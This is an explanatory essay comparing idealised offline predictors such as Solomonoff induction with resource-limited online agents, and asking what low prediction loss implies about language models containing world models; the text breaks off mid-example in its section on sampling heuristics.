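# Resource-limited online agents and idealised offline predictors: what each implies about learned models

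## Two kinds of learner and four differences between them

Some researchers argue that a system that predicts its data well enough must contain a model of whatever produces the data. Others argue that real learners, which have limited memory and time, do well by using shortcuts, so good predictions don't prove that a learner has such a model.

The dispute is mostly about large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* argues, for example, that predicting a physics professor's answer in an online transcript of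 a student's questions takes some physics. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* holds that language models more likely learn "bags of heuristics", loose collections of rules of thumb for guessing tokens, than a model of the world. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, in Communications of the ACM's *Language models wrestle with gaps in understanding*, takes a middle position, in which basic models of parts of the world work alongside shallower heuristics. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell (2025) describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a system that learned only from text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

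Those who argue for a model usually have in mind an idealised predictor with unlimited computation and memory. The standard example is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far, giving the shortest the most weight. Those who argue for shortcuts usually have in mind an online agent, which has to predict or act at each moment while it is still learning, and whose choices affect what it encounters next. These two learners differ in four respects, which need not occur together.

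### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a forecaster has thirty years of records from a weather station beside a reservoir, where the climate is steady. She fits a statistical model to the records on an ordinary computer, then uses it unaltered to estimate the chance of rain. Her model is an offline predictor because she fits it to a fixed set of data and judges it by how well it predicts more data of the same kind.

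If the forecaster revises her model every evening, once she knows whether it rained, she keeps learning during use. Her computer, the climate and the task stay the same, and her forecasts still don't affect the weather. If she instead stops revising the model during use, but first fits it on a computer with unlimited speed and memory, she may find patterns in the same thirty years of records that she had no time to look for before. If the only change is that the climate warms, the model slowly goes out of date.

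The last change is in how the output is used. Suppose the records also show how far the keeper opened the reservoir gates each day and how high the water then stood, and the forecaster uses them to build a program that decides when to open the gates. The data are still fixed, but the program now chooses actions. Engineers call this offline reinforcement learning. Even with nothing else changed, this has consequences. Suwandi (2026) points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that training does not constrain a model's predictions where the records contain no example, and a program that plans with the model can end up choosing exactly the actions whose results the model overestimates.

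The idealised cases do not fit the usual contrast either. Solomonoff induction revises its weights after every symbol, so it learns as it goes. It differs from an animal in that it has unlimited computation and its predictions do not affect the sequence. AIXI, an imaginary agent that uses the same kind of prediction to choose actions, learns while acting and also has no resource limit. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unconstrained but not computable.

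In practice the four differences affect one another. An agent that keeps learning keeps changing its behaviour, which changes the data it receives. The agents that Lewandowski and colleagues study create their own changing conditions in this way. But this is true of particular combinations, so anyone who relies on it in an argument has to show that the combination is present.

### Scoring a predictor

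The usual score for predictors that give probabilities is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose a bent coin lands heads three times in four. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 1 bit on every toss. At 90 per cent, the loss is only 0.15 bits when the coin lands heads but 3.32 when it lands tails, for an average of 0.94. At 75 per cent, the loss is 0.42 bits for heads and 2 for tails, for an average of 0.81. Nobody who knows only the coin's odds can expect a lower average. This minimum of 0.81 bits is the coin's entropy, the uncertainty that remains when the predictor has nothing more to learn about the odds.

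Regret is loss in excess of some standard of comparison, so it depends heavily on the standard chosen. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, compare the learner with one that knows the true distribution. Over 1,000 tosses of the bent coin, always predicting 50 per cent gives an expected regret of 189 bits, and always predicting 90 per cent gives 133. A learner that starts out knowing nothing about the coin can do better than both by counting. If it adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to its record and predicts the resulting fraction, its expected regret is only about 4 bits.

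Most of those 4 bits are lost in the early tosses, so Feder and colleagues use separate online and batch measures. The online measure averages the excess loss over the whole sequence, which in this example is about 0.004 bits a toss. The batch measure counts only the excess loss on the next toss after the learner has seen the others, which is less than 0.001 bits. Early mistakes don't harm an offline predictor, but they can harm an animal that has to eat while it is learning what is edible.

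The other common standard does not require a true distribution. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, compares an algorithm with the best single choice in hindsight, which makes sense even when the data do not come from a fixed source. This comparison can also make a learner look better than it is. Suppose the coin is replaced after 500 tosses with one that lands heads only one time in four, and the totals come out even. The best single prediction in hindsight is then 50 per cent, so a predictor that gave 50 per cent throughout has zero regret. Yet its loss is about 189 bits higher than that of a rival that changed its prediction when the coin changed. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) calls the stricter comparison, in which the standard changes over time, dynamic regret. In its strictest form, the rival makes the best possible choice at every step.

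The swap makes the process non-stationary. A process is stationary if any run of outcomes is as probable late in the record as early in it, although successive outcomes may still depend on one another, as rainy days do. Whether the environment is unchanging is a slightly different question, and the answer depends on how much of the environment one describes. If someone swaps the two coins every 500 tosses, the odds change according to a fixed rule. A predictor with a long memory can learn that rule, but for one that remembers only the last fifty tosses, the odds keep changing without warning.

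An asymptotic result is a theorem about what holds as data or computation grows without bound. Orabona's definition of a "no-regret" algorithm is asymptotic because it requires average regret per round to fall to zero or below in the limit. A predictor that gives foolish odds for the first million tosses and perfect odds ever after meets this definition, because its finite early loss shrinks to nothing when averaged over more and more tosses. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) gives a finite guarantee for an algorithm that shifts weight towards actions that have performed well. Its bound on the number of steps needed to bring average regret below a chosen level is proportional to the logarithm of the number of available actions, divided by the square of that level. Cutting the permitted regret to a tenth therefore raises the bound a hundredfold. Even so, a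 learner with a deadline can use this bound to plan, which it could not do with an asymptotic result alone.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

A "shortcut" in a neural network can mean a procedure that takes less computation than the one it replaces, or a cue that works in training and fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in the second sense, for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to harder tests.

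A procedure can take little computation and still be robust. For example, one can test whether a number is divisible by nine by checking whether the sum of its digits is, which avoids a long division and works for every whole number.

A cue can also be fragile without saving any computation. Mitchell describes a network that researchers trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. Malignant lesions in their collection more often had a ruler beside them, and the network came to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. This didn't make the network faster, since a classifier of this sort typically performs the same arithmetic on every picture whichever features it uses. Rulers may have been an easier pattern to find during training, but that would have reduced the work of training the network, not of running it.

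So evidence that a learner saves resources is not enough to show that it will fail outside the conditions it learned in, or vice versa. Here, "shortcut" on its own means a substitute that uses fewer resources, and "brittle" describes a learner that fails outside those conditions.

### How much a "world model" has to be

In 1943, before the field existed, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. The term "world model" has never had a precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out at the start. Its current uses range from nearly empty to very demanding.

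The least demanding definition of a world model comes from an opinion paper. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a distribution over starting states. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Dubois concludes that language models are a "degenerate special case" of world models. This follows from the definition, but a program that chose tokens at random would also qualify. Dubois grants that the transition is trivial, and everything the network has learned is in its choice of token. Dubois also says that this framing predicts internal models of the world inside language models. The definition does not support that prediction, because the random program meets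 it without having any such model. The claim needs separate evidence, which Dubois draws from experiments on networks' internal activations.

The term "world model" has a more substantial use in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. There it means a component that predicts what will follow a given action. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a large network to model a game environment and then a small controller to play using that model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the idea to text, using a model that takes the interaction history and the agent's current action and generates the next observation, such as a search result. This definition describes what the model does and leaves open how the network does it.

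Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, instead say that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, turns its internal activations into a simplified description of the state of the world. They exclude trivial cases, where a function of the same kind could compute the description directly from the input, since the network would then have learned nothing by containing it. Accurate prediction alone is not enough, so they see no model of the game in a table that lists the tic-tac-toe board after every possible sequence of moves, although it would predict perfectly. They do not require the network to be able to work out the results of actions.

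The demanding uses do require it. Mitchell describes human world models as compressed, simulatable and causal, and she uses a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT to show how far short of that a model can fall. The lowest level is a lookup table. The next is a map of the solar system, followed by an orrery, which is a mechanical model whose planets move. The highest is a simulator that includes gravity and can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. In 2025 Mitchell judged that there was evidence of maps and something like orreries in language models, but not much evidence of detailed causal simulators.

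The claim that language models have world models in Dubois's sense is therefore compatible with the claim that they lack a causal simulator. From here on, "world model" has a meaning between the two, an internal structure from which one can recover the states of the environment and how they change. This definition is stricter than Li and colleagues' because it includes change, but less strict than the top of Andreas's ladder.

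### Five learners

A language model has two rows in the table below because its position depends on whether it is being trained or used. The training row covers next-token prediction on a fixed collection of text. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, which makes the model's own outputs part of the data. When the model uses tools such as a browser or a terminal, it acts in a changing environment, much as an animal does, but its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) usually stay fixed. It can still adapt to examples in its input text, which is why *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* places advanced language models between lookup tables and humans.

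| Learner | When it learns | Resources | Environment | Predicts or acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | After every symbol | Unlimited | One fixed generating process, whose output may shift | Predicts only |
| Weather service, refitted yearly | Once a year, from an archive | Limited | Changes slowly, with climate and instruments | Predicts only |
| Foraging animal | While it acts | Limited | Changes, partly because the animal eats the food | Acts |
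| Language model in training | From a fixed collection of text | Limited | Unchanging | Predicts only |
| Same model in use with tools | Within the current text only; weights fixed | Limited | Changes, partly through the model's own actions | Acts |

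## What the limit theorems prove about prediction, and what they leave open

The case for world models starts from the fact that no predictor can achieve a lower average log loss than one that gives every outcome its true probability. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this by describing the process behind the data as a perfect model of itself. A predictor that reaches the lowest possible loss must therefore assign the same probabilities as that process to what happens next. The theorems establish much less about whether the predictor must also resemble the process internally.

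### Why the true probabilities score best

Write p(x) for the true probability of an outcome x, given everything that came before it, and q(x) for the probability that the predictor gave. The expected log loss is the average of log 1/q(x), weighted by the true probabilities. It splits into two sums:

expected loss = Σ p(x) log [1/p(x)] + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The first sum is the entropy of the source, which the predictor can't alter. The second is the excess loss, or Kullback-Leibler divergence. It can't be negative, because the natural logarithm of a positive number r is never more than r − 1, and equals it only when r is 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for r and averaging over the outcomes shows that the divergence is at least the sum of the p's minus the sum of the q's, which is never negative. The divergence is zero only when q(x) equals p(x) for every outcome that can occur. For a predictor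 of the bent coin, the divergence at each toss is the expected regret on that toss.

The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the document's log loss is the sum of its tokens' log losses. A lemma in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that the average next-token loss times the document's length, minus the entropy of the true distribution, equals the divergence between the true and predicted distributions over whole documents. A predictor with the lowest possible next-token loss therefore gives every document the right probability. Predicting one token at a time doesn't in itself confine a learner to local patterns, because to reach that loss it must also capture how an essay's last page depends on its first.

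A low average loss doesn't rule out large errors on rare cases, though. If a kind of passage comes up once in a million tokens and the predictor loses an extra 10 bits each time, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per token. A kind of passage that never comes up adds nothing, whatever the predictor would do with it. And since nobody knows the entropy of human text, we can't tell how much of a measured loss is excess.

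### Solomonoff's mixture and its bound

The true probabilities are normally unknown. The predictions of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, still approach them if some computer program could calculate those probabilities.

The method uses a Bayesian mixture, which assigns a list of candidate processes weights that add up to one. The mixture's probability for a sequence is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities for it. Its probability for the next symbol is the probability of the sequence with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. This shifts weight towards the candidates that have predicted well.

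Solomonoff's list contains every process whose probabilities a program can compute. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gets the weights by imagining that fair coin tosses choose each bit of a program for a universal computer, one that can run any program. A given program of n bits then has probability 1 in 2ⁿ, so every extra bit halves its weight. The mixture's probability for a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with that string. Some programs stop, or run for ever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of the next bit add up to less than one, and Hutter rescales them. The complexity of a process, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

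The proof uses the fact that the mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is the true process's probability multiplied by its weight. The mixture's probability for any sequence is therefore at least as large as that term, a property that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls dominance. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true process by at most the logarithm of one over the weight. With Solomonoff's weights, this bound is K bits for the entire sequence, however long it is, up to a constant that depends on the choice of universal computer.

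For binary data, there is a further step from log loss to the probabilities themselves. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the mixture gives it z, then 2(y − z)² is never more than the divergence at that step, measured in natural logarithms. K bits are K × ln 2 in those units. Leaving out the constant, this gives

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

For a process with K = 1000, which a 125-byte program could compute, the total expected squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 347, so the errors must eventually shrink toward zero. But an error just above 0.1 adds only about 0.01 to the total, so the bound still allows errors of that size on up to about 34,700 steps, and errors just above 0.01 on nearly 3.5 million.

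The theorem leaves open when the large errors occur. For example, a program might print 0s up to some arbitrary position and 1s from there on. Specifying a position among the first million takes about 20 bits, so this program is only slightly longer than one that prints 0s forever. If the switch comes after 900,000 steps, the mixture will predict almost perfectly up to that point and then make a large error, which an observer could not have foreseen from its earlier predictions.

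The bound on squared error also does not control the number of wrong guesses. Hutter gives an example in which a predictor that knew the process would have a chance of about 1/n² of guessing wrongly at step n, while the mixture's chance would be about 1/n. The squared-error bound permits this, even though the mixture would make infinitely many mistakes on average and the other predictor only finitely many. He proves a separate result that rules this out. If a predictor that knew the process would make E errors on average, the mixture makes at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is K × ln 2 plus a constant. For K = 1000, again ignoring the constant, the mixture makes at most 693 extra errors on a sequence with no randomness, where E is zero. If E is 100,000, it makes at most about 12,500 more, or 12 per cent. If E is 10 million, the excess is at most about 1 per cent. *Convergence and Error Bounds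 for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends results of this kind to any finite alphabet, so they apply to tokens as well as bits.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* states explicitly that the mixture can predict well without identifying the true process. The mixture contains the true process and every rival that predicts equally well. Data change the relative weight of two candidates only if the candidates gave the data different probabilities. For example, one program might compute the positions of the planets from gravity, and another from epicycles adjusted to give exactly the same answers. No observation would ever favour either program, so their relative weights would stay at their initial values, which are set by the programs' lengths.

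### Pasts that an optimal predictor must tell apart

A stronger claim about what goes on inside a predictor comes from computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics that studies how processes carry information from their past into their future. Its central idea is to group together pasts that imply the same probabilities for every possible future. Physicists call these groups causal states, although the definition refers only to prediction, not to causes.

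If a coin has fixed but unknown odds, two records with the same numbers of heads and tails support the same predictions about future tosses, so a predictor can ignore the order and keep only the two counts. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang et al.) identifies settings like this one, and others with hidden states that change over time, in which a probability distribution over the hidden quantity is sufficient for prediction. For the coin, this is a distribution over its possible odds.

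Order matters in other processes. One example is a machine that prints 0s and 1s by tossing a fair coin. On tails it prints a 0, and on heads it prints two 1s before tossing again, so every completed run of 1s has an even length. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and if the number is odd, the next symbol is certain to be 1. These two cases are the causal states, and an optimal predictor has to distinguish them. Its average loss is 0.67 bits per symbol, compared with 0.92 for a predictor that ignores the past and always gives 1 a probability of two thirds, its overall frequency.

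Here prediction does force some structure on the predictor. A predictor that reads each symbol once and keeps only an internal memory must hold something different in that memory after an odd run than after an even one, because otherwise it would make the same prediction in both cases. Anyone who could read the memory could recover the machine's state.

However, the result depends on the predictor being exactly optimal. Suppose a predictor uses only the last ten symbols and looks up its prediction in a table of the 1,024 possible combinations. It fails to determine the machine's state only when all ten symbols are 1s, which happens once in 32 steps. Its average loss is just 0.008 bits above the minimum. With a window of twenty symbols, the excess falls to about 0.0002 bits. A predictor can therefore score very close to the optimum without tracking the machine's state through long runs of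 1s, and all its mistakes will occur in those runs.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can access the earlier text again at each new token, so they could compute a state only when a prediction depends on it. The theorem doesn't require them to compute the state beforehand, and whether trained transformers do so anyway is an empirical question.

### The argument from prediction to a world model

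The argument that language models must contain world models uses these results, usually without stating them, together with some claims about text and training. Its steps are as follows:

1. A predictor can lower its loss only by capturing the regularities in its data.
2. The regularities in text come from the world, including the people who wrote the text.
3. Training brings the loss close to its minimum.
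4. So the trained model represents the world.

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He said that a network trained to predict text may look as if it learns only statistical correlations, but that to compress them really well it has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text. He called text "a projection of the world". His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict the name, a reader has to have followed the clues. In a talk at Stanford the same year (transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI*, 2023), he described prediction as the way to "operationalize understanding", or make it measurable.

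*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes a broader claim. It claims that what a predictor can learn from a collection of texts is limited by the structure of the world that all the texts together imply, rather than by the ability of their most capable author.

The detective novel is a good example because the correct name depends on the plot, but that name contributes very little to the loss. With eight equally likely suspects, a predictor that can't follow the plot loses 3 bits on that token, or 0.00003 bits per token over a novel of 100,000 tokens. A predictor might also do better than chance by using genre conventions, for instance by giving a lower probability to the first suspect the police arrest. Predicting other tokens requires much less than solving the crime. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares how GPT-2,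 an early OpenAI language model, predicts different groups of tokens with how a model labels parts of speech. The two processes are similar for some groups, and the paper suggests that predicting those tokens accurately requires grammar rather than an understanding of what the sentence is for.

Defenders can reply that understanding the plot helps predict more than the name. The confession, the explanation of the alibi and the other characters' reactions all depend on who did it. The same ability to infer motives helps with court reports, biographies and gossip. Over trillions of tokens, these small improvements in prediction add up. This is a fair reply to the claim that there is too little to gain from following a plot, but it doesn't show that the gain is large enough for training to find it before easier improvements.

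### Different mechanisms with the same predictions

Even a predictor that always predicts the murderer's name correctly might use any of several procedures. The log-loss theorem determines the probabilities that an optimal predictor gives, and the causal-state result determines which pasts it must distinguish. Neither determines how the predictor produces those probabilities, and it could even use a lookup table like Li and colleagues' list of tic-tac-toe boards.

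Defenders answer that a table is impossible for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, far more than any network could store. The network therefore has to compress, and the shortest description of the data may be a description of whatever produced them. Sutskever's remark about compression relies on this idea.

The reply rules out a complete table but not a large collection of rules of thumb, which is also a compressed description. The shortest program for the data may also take much too long to run. Finzi and colleagues point to pseudorandom number generators, which are short programs whose output is thought to be indistinguishable from coin tosses to any reasonably fast predictor. A network need not use the shortest description when a longer one is quicker.

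A more technical reply rests on a theorem in *All or None* (Marconato et al., 2025). The theorem concerns next-token predictors that give exactly the same probabilities, even if their internal representations have different numbers of dimensions. Under suitable conditions, a linear property of the representations holds either in all of these predictors or in none. One such property is that a single simple operation on the representation corresponds to a relation like that between a country and its capital. Identical predictions therefore constrain a model's representations to some extent, which is good evidence against the view that predictions tell us nothing about them. But the theorem assumes identical predictions, which two real networks never quite have, and it covers the representations a model arrives at rather than the steps by which it arrives at them.

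### What text leaves out

What people write next depends on both the preceding text and circumstances outside it, such as the facts of the matter and the writer's intentions. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) separates three distributions that discussions of language models often treat as one. The full conditional distribution gives the probability of the next token given both the preceding text and those circumstances. The text-only distribution averages over the circumstances, weighting each by its probability given the text. The third is the distribution that a particular model has learned.

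A diary entry might begin "I woke up and looked outside. It was". In the full distribution, the next word depends on the weather that morning, while in the text-only distribution it depends on how often diary entries with this opening go on to mention sun, rain or snow. A predictor that sees only text can at best match the text-only distribution. The two distributions agree only when the text already contains everything about the circumstances that is relevant to the next word.

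Corielli gives a small model in which the gap between them can mislead. A source has two regimes, each of which tends to persist. In one, 0s and 1s strictly alternate, and in the other, each symbol is the toss of a fair coin. The predictor receives the symbols but not the regime. Suppose the coin happens to alternate for a while, and the predictor correctly assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the alternating regime, given the symbols so far. It then assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the next symbol being different from the last, which is the 90 per cent plus half of the remaining 10. The entropy of its prediction is 0.29 bits, while the entropy of the coin is 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap, and proves that it can arise even for a predictor with unlimited capacity that has learned the text-only distribution perfectly.

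Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, doesn't close the gap. If the true regime is the alternating one, doubling the temperature in this example raises the chance of an impossible symbol from 5 to about 19 per cent and gives the predictor no more information about which regime it is in.

Corielli calls the predictor's confidence "false authority", which is a little harsh. When this predictor gives the alternating regime a probability of 90 per cent, it is right nine times in ten. But it is still wrong in the remaining tenth of cases, and more training on the same kind of text would not help with those.

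Outside evidence would help. Corielli adds a signal, such as a search result or tool output, that reports the regime correctly with a known probability. If a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time points to the coin, the predictor's probability for the alternating regime falls from 90 to 69 per cent, so alternation is still more likely. The coin becomes more likely only if the signal is right more than 90 per cent of the time, because the predictor starts with a 90 per cent probability for alternation. Only a perfectly reliable signal closes the gap completely. These results assume that the predictor has learned to treat the signal as evidence.

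People who think language models learn about the world can accept this result and still point out that real text is much richer than a string of 0s and 1s. Many people write about the same events, and their accounts are evidence about those events. If three independent witnesses, each right four times in five, agree on one of two equally likely stories, the odds in its favour are 64 to 1. A predictor given all three accounts can therefore assign that story a much higher probability than any single account would justify. But if two witnesses copied from the third, the odds are only 4 to 1.

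*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) formally analyses whether the hidden concepts behind text can in principle be recovered from next-token prediction, up to an equivalence class, meaning a set of alternatives that fit the data equally well. Observation alone could hardly reveal more. If two states of the world would have left the same traces in the text, a predictor can at best divide its probability between them.

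### How near training comes to the minimum

Solomonoff's predictor reaches the minimum in the limit, but nobody can build it because its probabilities are not computable. As Hutter notes, a computer can approximate them ever more closely, but we can't tell how close it has come. The theorem therefore can't apply directly to any trained network.

Defenders of the argument need only the claim that large networks, given enough data, end up with nearly the right probabilities. *I Predict Therefore I Am* starts from the claim that a model's predictions converge to the true conditional distribution, given sufficient training data, a sufficiently expressive network and proper optimisation. These conditions are standard in work of this type, as the paper says, but they are assumptions about training, not findings.

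*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes one way the last assumption can fail. In training, a language model normally predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it has to continue from its own output. For example, a model might be trained to write out routes on a map where several roads leave a central square and never meet again. Only the choice of road at the square requires planning. In training, once the model is given the correct first step, it can get the rest by following the road, and these easy steps give it little help in learning to choose the right road. In use, a wrong choice at the square ruins the whole route. The paper shows that two different kinds of network, a transformer and Mamba, fail on a minimal planning task because teacher forcing lets them fit the training data by relying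 on the correct steps they are given instead of learning to plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's result is evidence that a network can fit its training data closely and still lack the regularity that the task was about. This is consistent with the log-loss theorem, because a predictor with the true probabilities would get the first step right, so the networks had not reached the minimum loss. The result doesn't show that networks can never learn to plan, and Bachmann and Nagarajan propose training on several tokens at once as a remedy.

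A model may get very close to the minimum without tracking the hidden state. For the machine that prints 1s in pairs, a predictor that looks at a short window may do almost as well as one that tracks the state. This weakens another possible defence, that models needn't reach the minimum as long as they keep getting closer to it. For natural text, how far models remain from the minimum is unknown. In August 2026, *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* still described why token prediction produces broadly useful representations as "incompletely understood".

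### Text and truth

A model that reached the minimum expected loss would give the right probabilities for text, which are not the same as the probabilities that what the text asserts is true. If nine in ten texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra and one in ten with Sydney, the lowest possible expected loss on that word is 0.47 bits, and a model reaches it by giving Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 10 per cent. A model that gave Canberra 99.9 per cent and Sydney the rest would be closer to the truth about Australia, but its expected loss would be 1 bit, more than twice as high.

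For much of training, the difference between predicting text and describing the world matters little, because most of what helps with the first also helps with the second. The two goals diverge later, when what remains to learn includes people's particular mistakes, and on questions that nobody can answer. Most texts that begin "The cure for the common cold is" are jokes, advertisements or folk remedies, so even if a model had somehow worked out a cure, that cure would be a poor prediction of how such a text continues. Rewording the prompt doesn't necessarily help, because a passage in today's text that claims to come from a medical textbook of 2090 is probably fiction. Training a model to answer questions changes the kind of text it predicts, but the examples still have to come from somebody who has the answers. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues on related grounds that one shouldn't read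 a language model's token probabilities as probabilities about the world.

Sutskever responds to the part of this objection that concerns human knowledge. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he disputes the claim that next-token prediction can never surpass human performance. He suggests that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists, and the model would extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people. This may well produce useful new ideas, but the log-loss theorem can't show that it would, because the theorem covers only the kinds of text that actually occur, and nobody has written down what this imaginary person would say.

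A better reply defends world models without defending superhuman ability. Noticing which writers are careful helps to predict who will write Sydney and who will write Canberra. Careful writers agree with one another mostly because they agree with the facts, so a record of the facts, kept separate from what any particular writer believes, would also help a predictor. On this view, a model might represent the right answer internally even while it predicts the wrong one. That is quite possible, but the predictions alone can't establish it, because a model that had only learned which kinds of writer favour which city could give exactly the same probabilities.

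## Why shortcuts can be rational when time, memory and data are limited

The theorems about ideal prediction ignore how much computation it takes. Solomonoff's mixture, for example, weighs every program before predicting each new symbol. For a learner with limited time and memory, the most accurate procedure it could run may not improve its predictions enough to justify the extra resources. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have all tried to say what such a learner should do, but they disagree about what it should maximise.

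### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in papers published in 1955 and 1956 that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level, looking at the options one at a time and taking the first that reaches it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she can take it without looking at the other five.

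Satisficing doesn't in itself maximise anything, but in simple cases one can calculate the best aspiration level. Suppose a flat-hunter scores flats from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and she deducts 2 points for the time and trouble of each viewing. If she already had a flat scoring 80, another viewing would have a 20 per cent chance of turning up a better one, by 10 points on average. The expected gain of 2 points equals the deduction, so she should stop once she finds a flat scoring at least 80. On average she will see five flats and take one that scores 90, less 10 points for the viewings. If she deducted 8 points per viewing, her best aspiration level would fall to 60 and she would see two or three flats on average. Lieder and Griffiths cite a more general result, that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best available strategy for certain problems in which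 gathering information uses up resources.

These calculations hold the agent's design fixed. The flat-hunter always looks at flats one by one and compares each with a threshold, and only the threshold varies. A quite different procedure might serve her better.

### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Working out that action takes time, and the situation can change in the meantime. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and under tournament rules it loses on the clock. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed optimising the agent's whole program rather than each action.

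An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l that machine M can run

Here E is a class of environments, V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program in them, and "argmax" means the choice that makes V largest. The formula has no separate penalty for slow thinking because V already includes the effects of slow thinking on what happens in the world.

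Such a program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, so the number of programs that fit in it is enormous but finite, and at least one of them must do best against a given set of opponents. Finding it is hard, and Russell and Subramanian prove their results for much simpler cases. In one, a letter-sorting machine can choose among several procedures for reading an address, each with a known quality q and running time t. If every second lowers the score by c, the best program runs only the procedure with the largest value of q − ct. Suppose one procedure has a quality of 0.90 and takes one second, while another has a quality of 0.97 and takes three. The slower procedure scores higher when c is 0.02 (0.91 to 0.88), but the faster one does when c is 0.05 (0.85 to 0.82).

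Uncertainty about the deadline can also favour a worse procedure. In one of their examples, two procedures have qualities of 0.5 and 0.7 and take 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The better procedure has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.21. The worse one has a 50 per cent chance, which gives 0.25.

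A machine with limited resources can still do better with a model of its environment than with a shortcut. When the environment is the machine that prints 1s in pairs, tracking its state takes one bit of memory, far less than the table of ten-symbol windows, and gives better predictions. Anyone who argues that limited resources favour shortcuts over models therefore has to show that the shortcut uses fewer resources on the limited machine in question.

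### Charging for thought

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people, under the name resource rationality. Applied directly, the definition would have them compare every mind a brain could support over an entire life. To make the problem manageable, they divide life into separate decisions and charge each one for the resources it uses:

h* = argmax [expected utility of the result − expected cost of computation], over every heuristic h that the brain can carry out

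The burden of using a heuristic, or rule of thumb, depends on how much attention and memory it takes up, for how long, and how useful those resources would have been elsewhere. A mind is also limited to the heuristics available to it. Lieder and Griffiths suggest, for example, that a mind may be able to count and recall things but have no basic operation for applying Bayes' theorem.

Economists had already studied the resources people use to gather information, such as the time a shopper spends going from shop to shop to compare prices. Resource rationality also covers the resources people use to think about that information. A shopper who imagines every situation in which she might use a product does more mental work than one who only compares prices, even if both visited the same shops.

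The formula assumes that someone knows how well each heuristic performs in the true environment. Lieder and Griffiths also give a weaker version, in which a heuristic only has to be the best one given what has been learned about the environment through experience and evolution. By this standard, a heuristic that fails in unfamiliar conditions can still have been the right one to use.

### How many imagined outcomes are enough

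In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) work out how much thought a simple choice is worth. In one example, a driver going to the airport must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. He can imagine one possible state of the traffic, note which route would be quicker, and then imagine another. Each imagined outcome is a sample, and he takes the route that is quicker in most of them.

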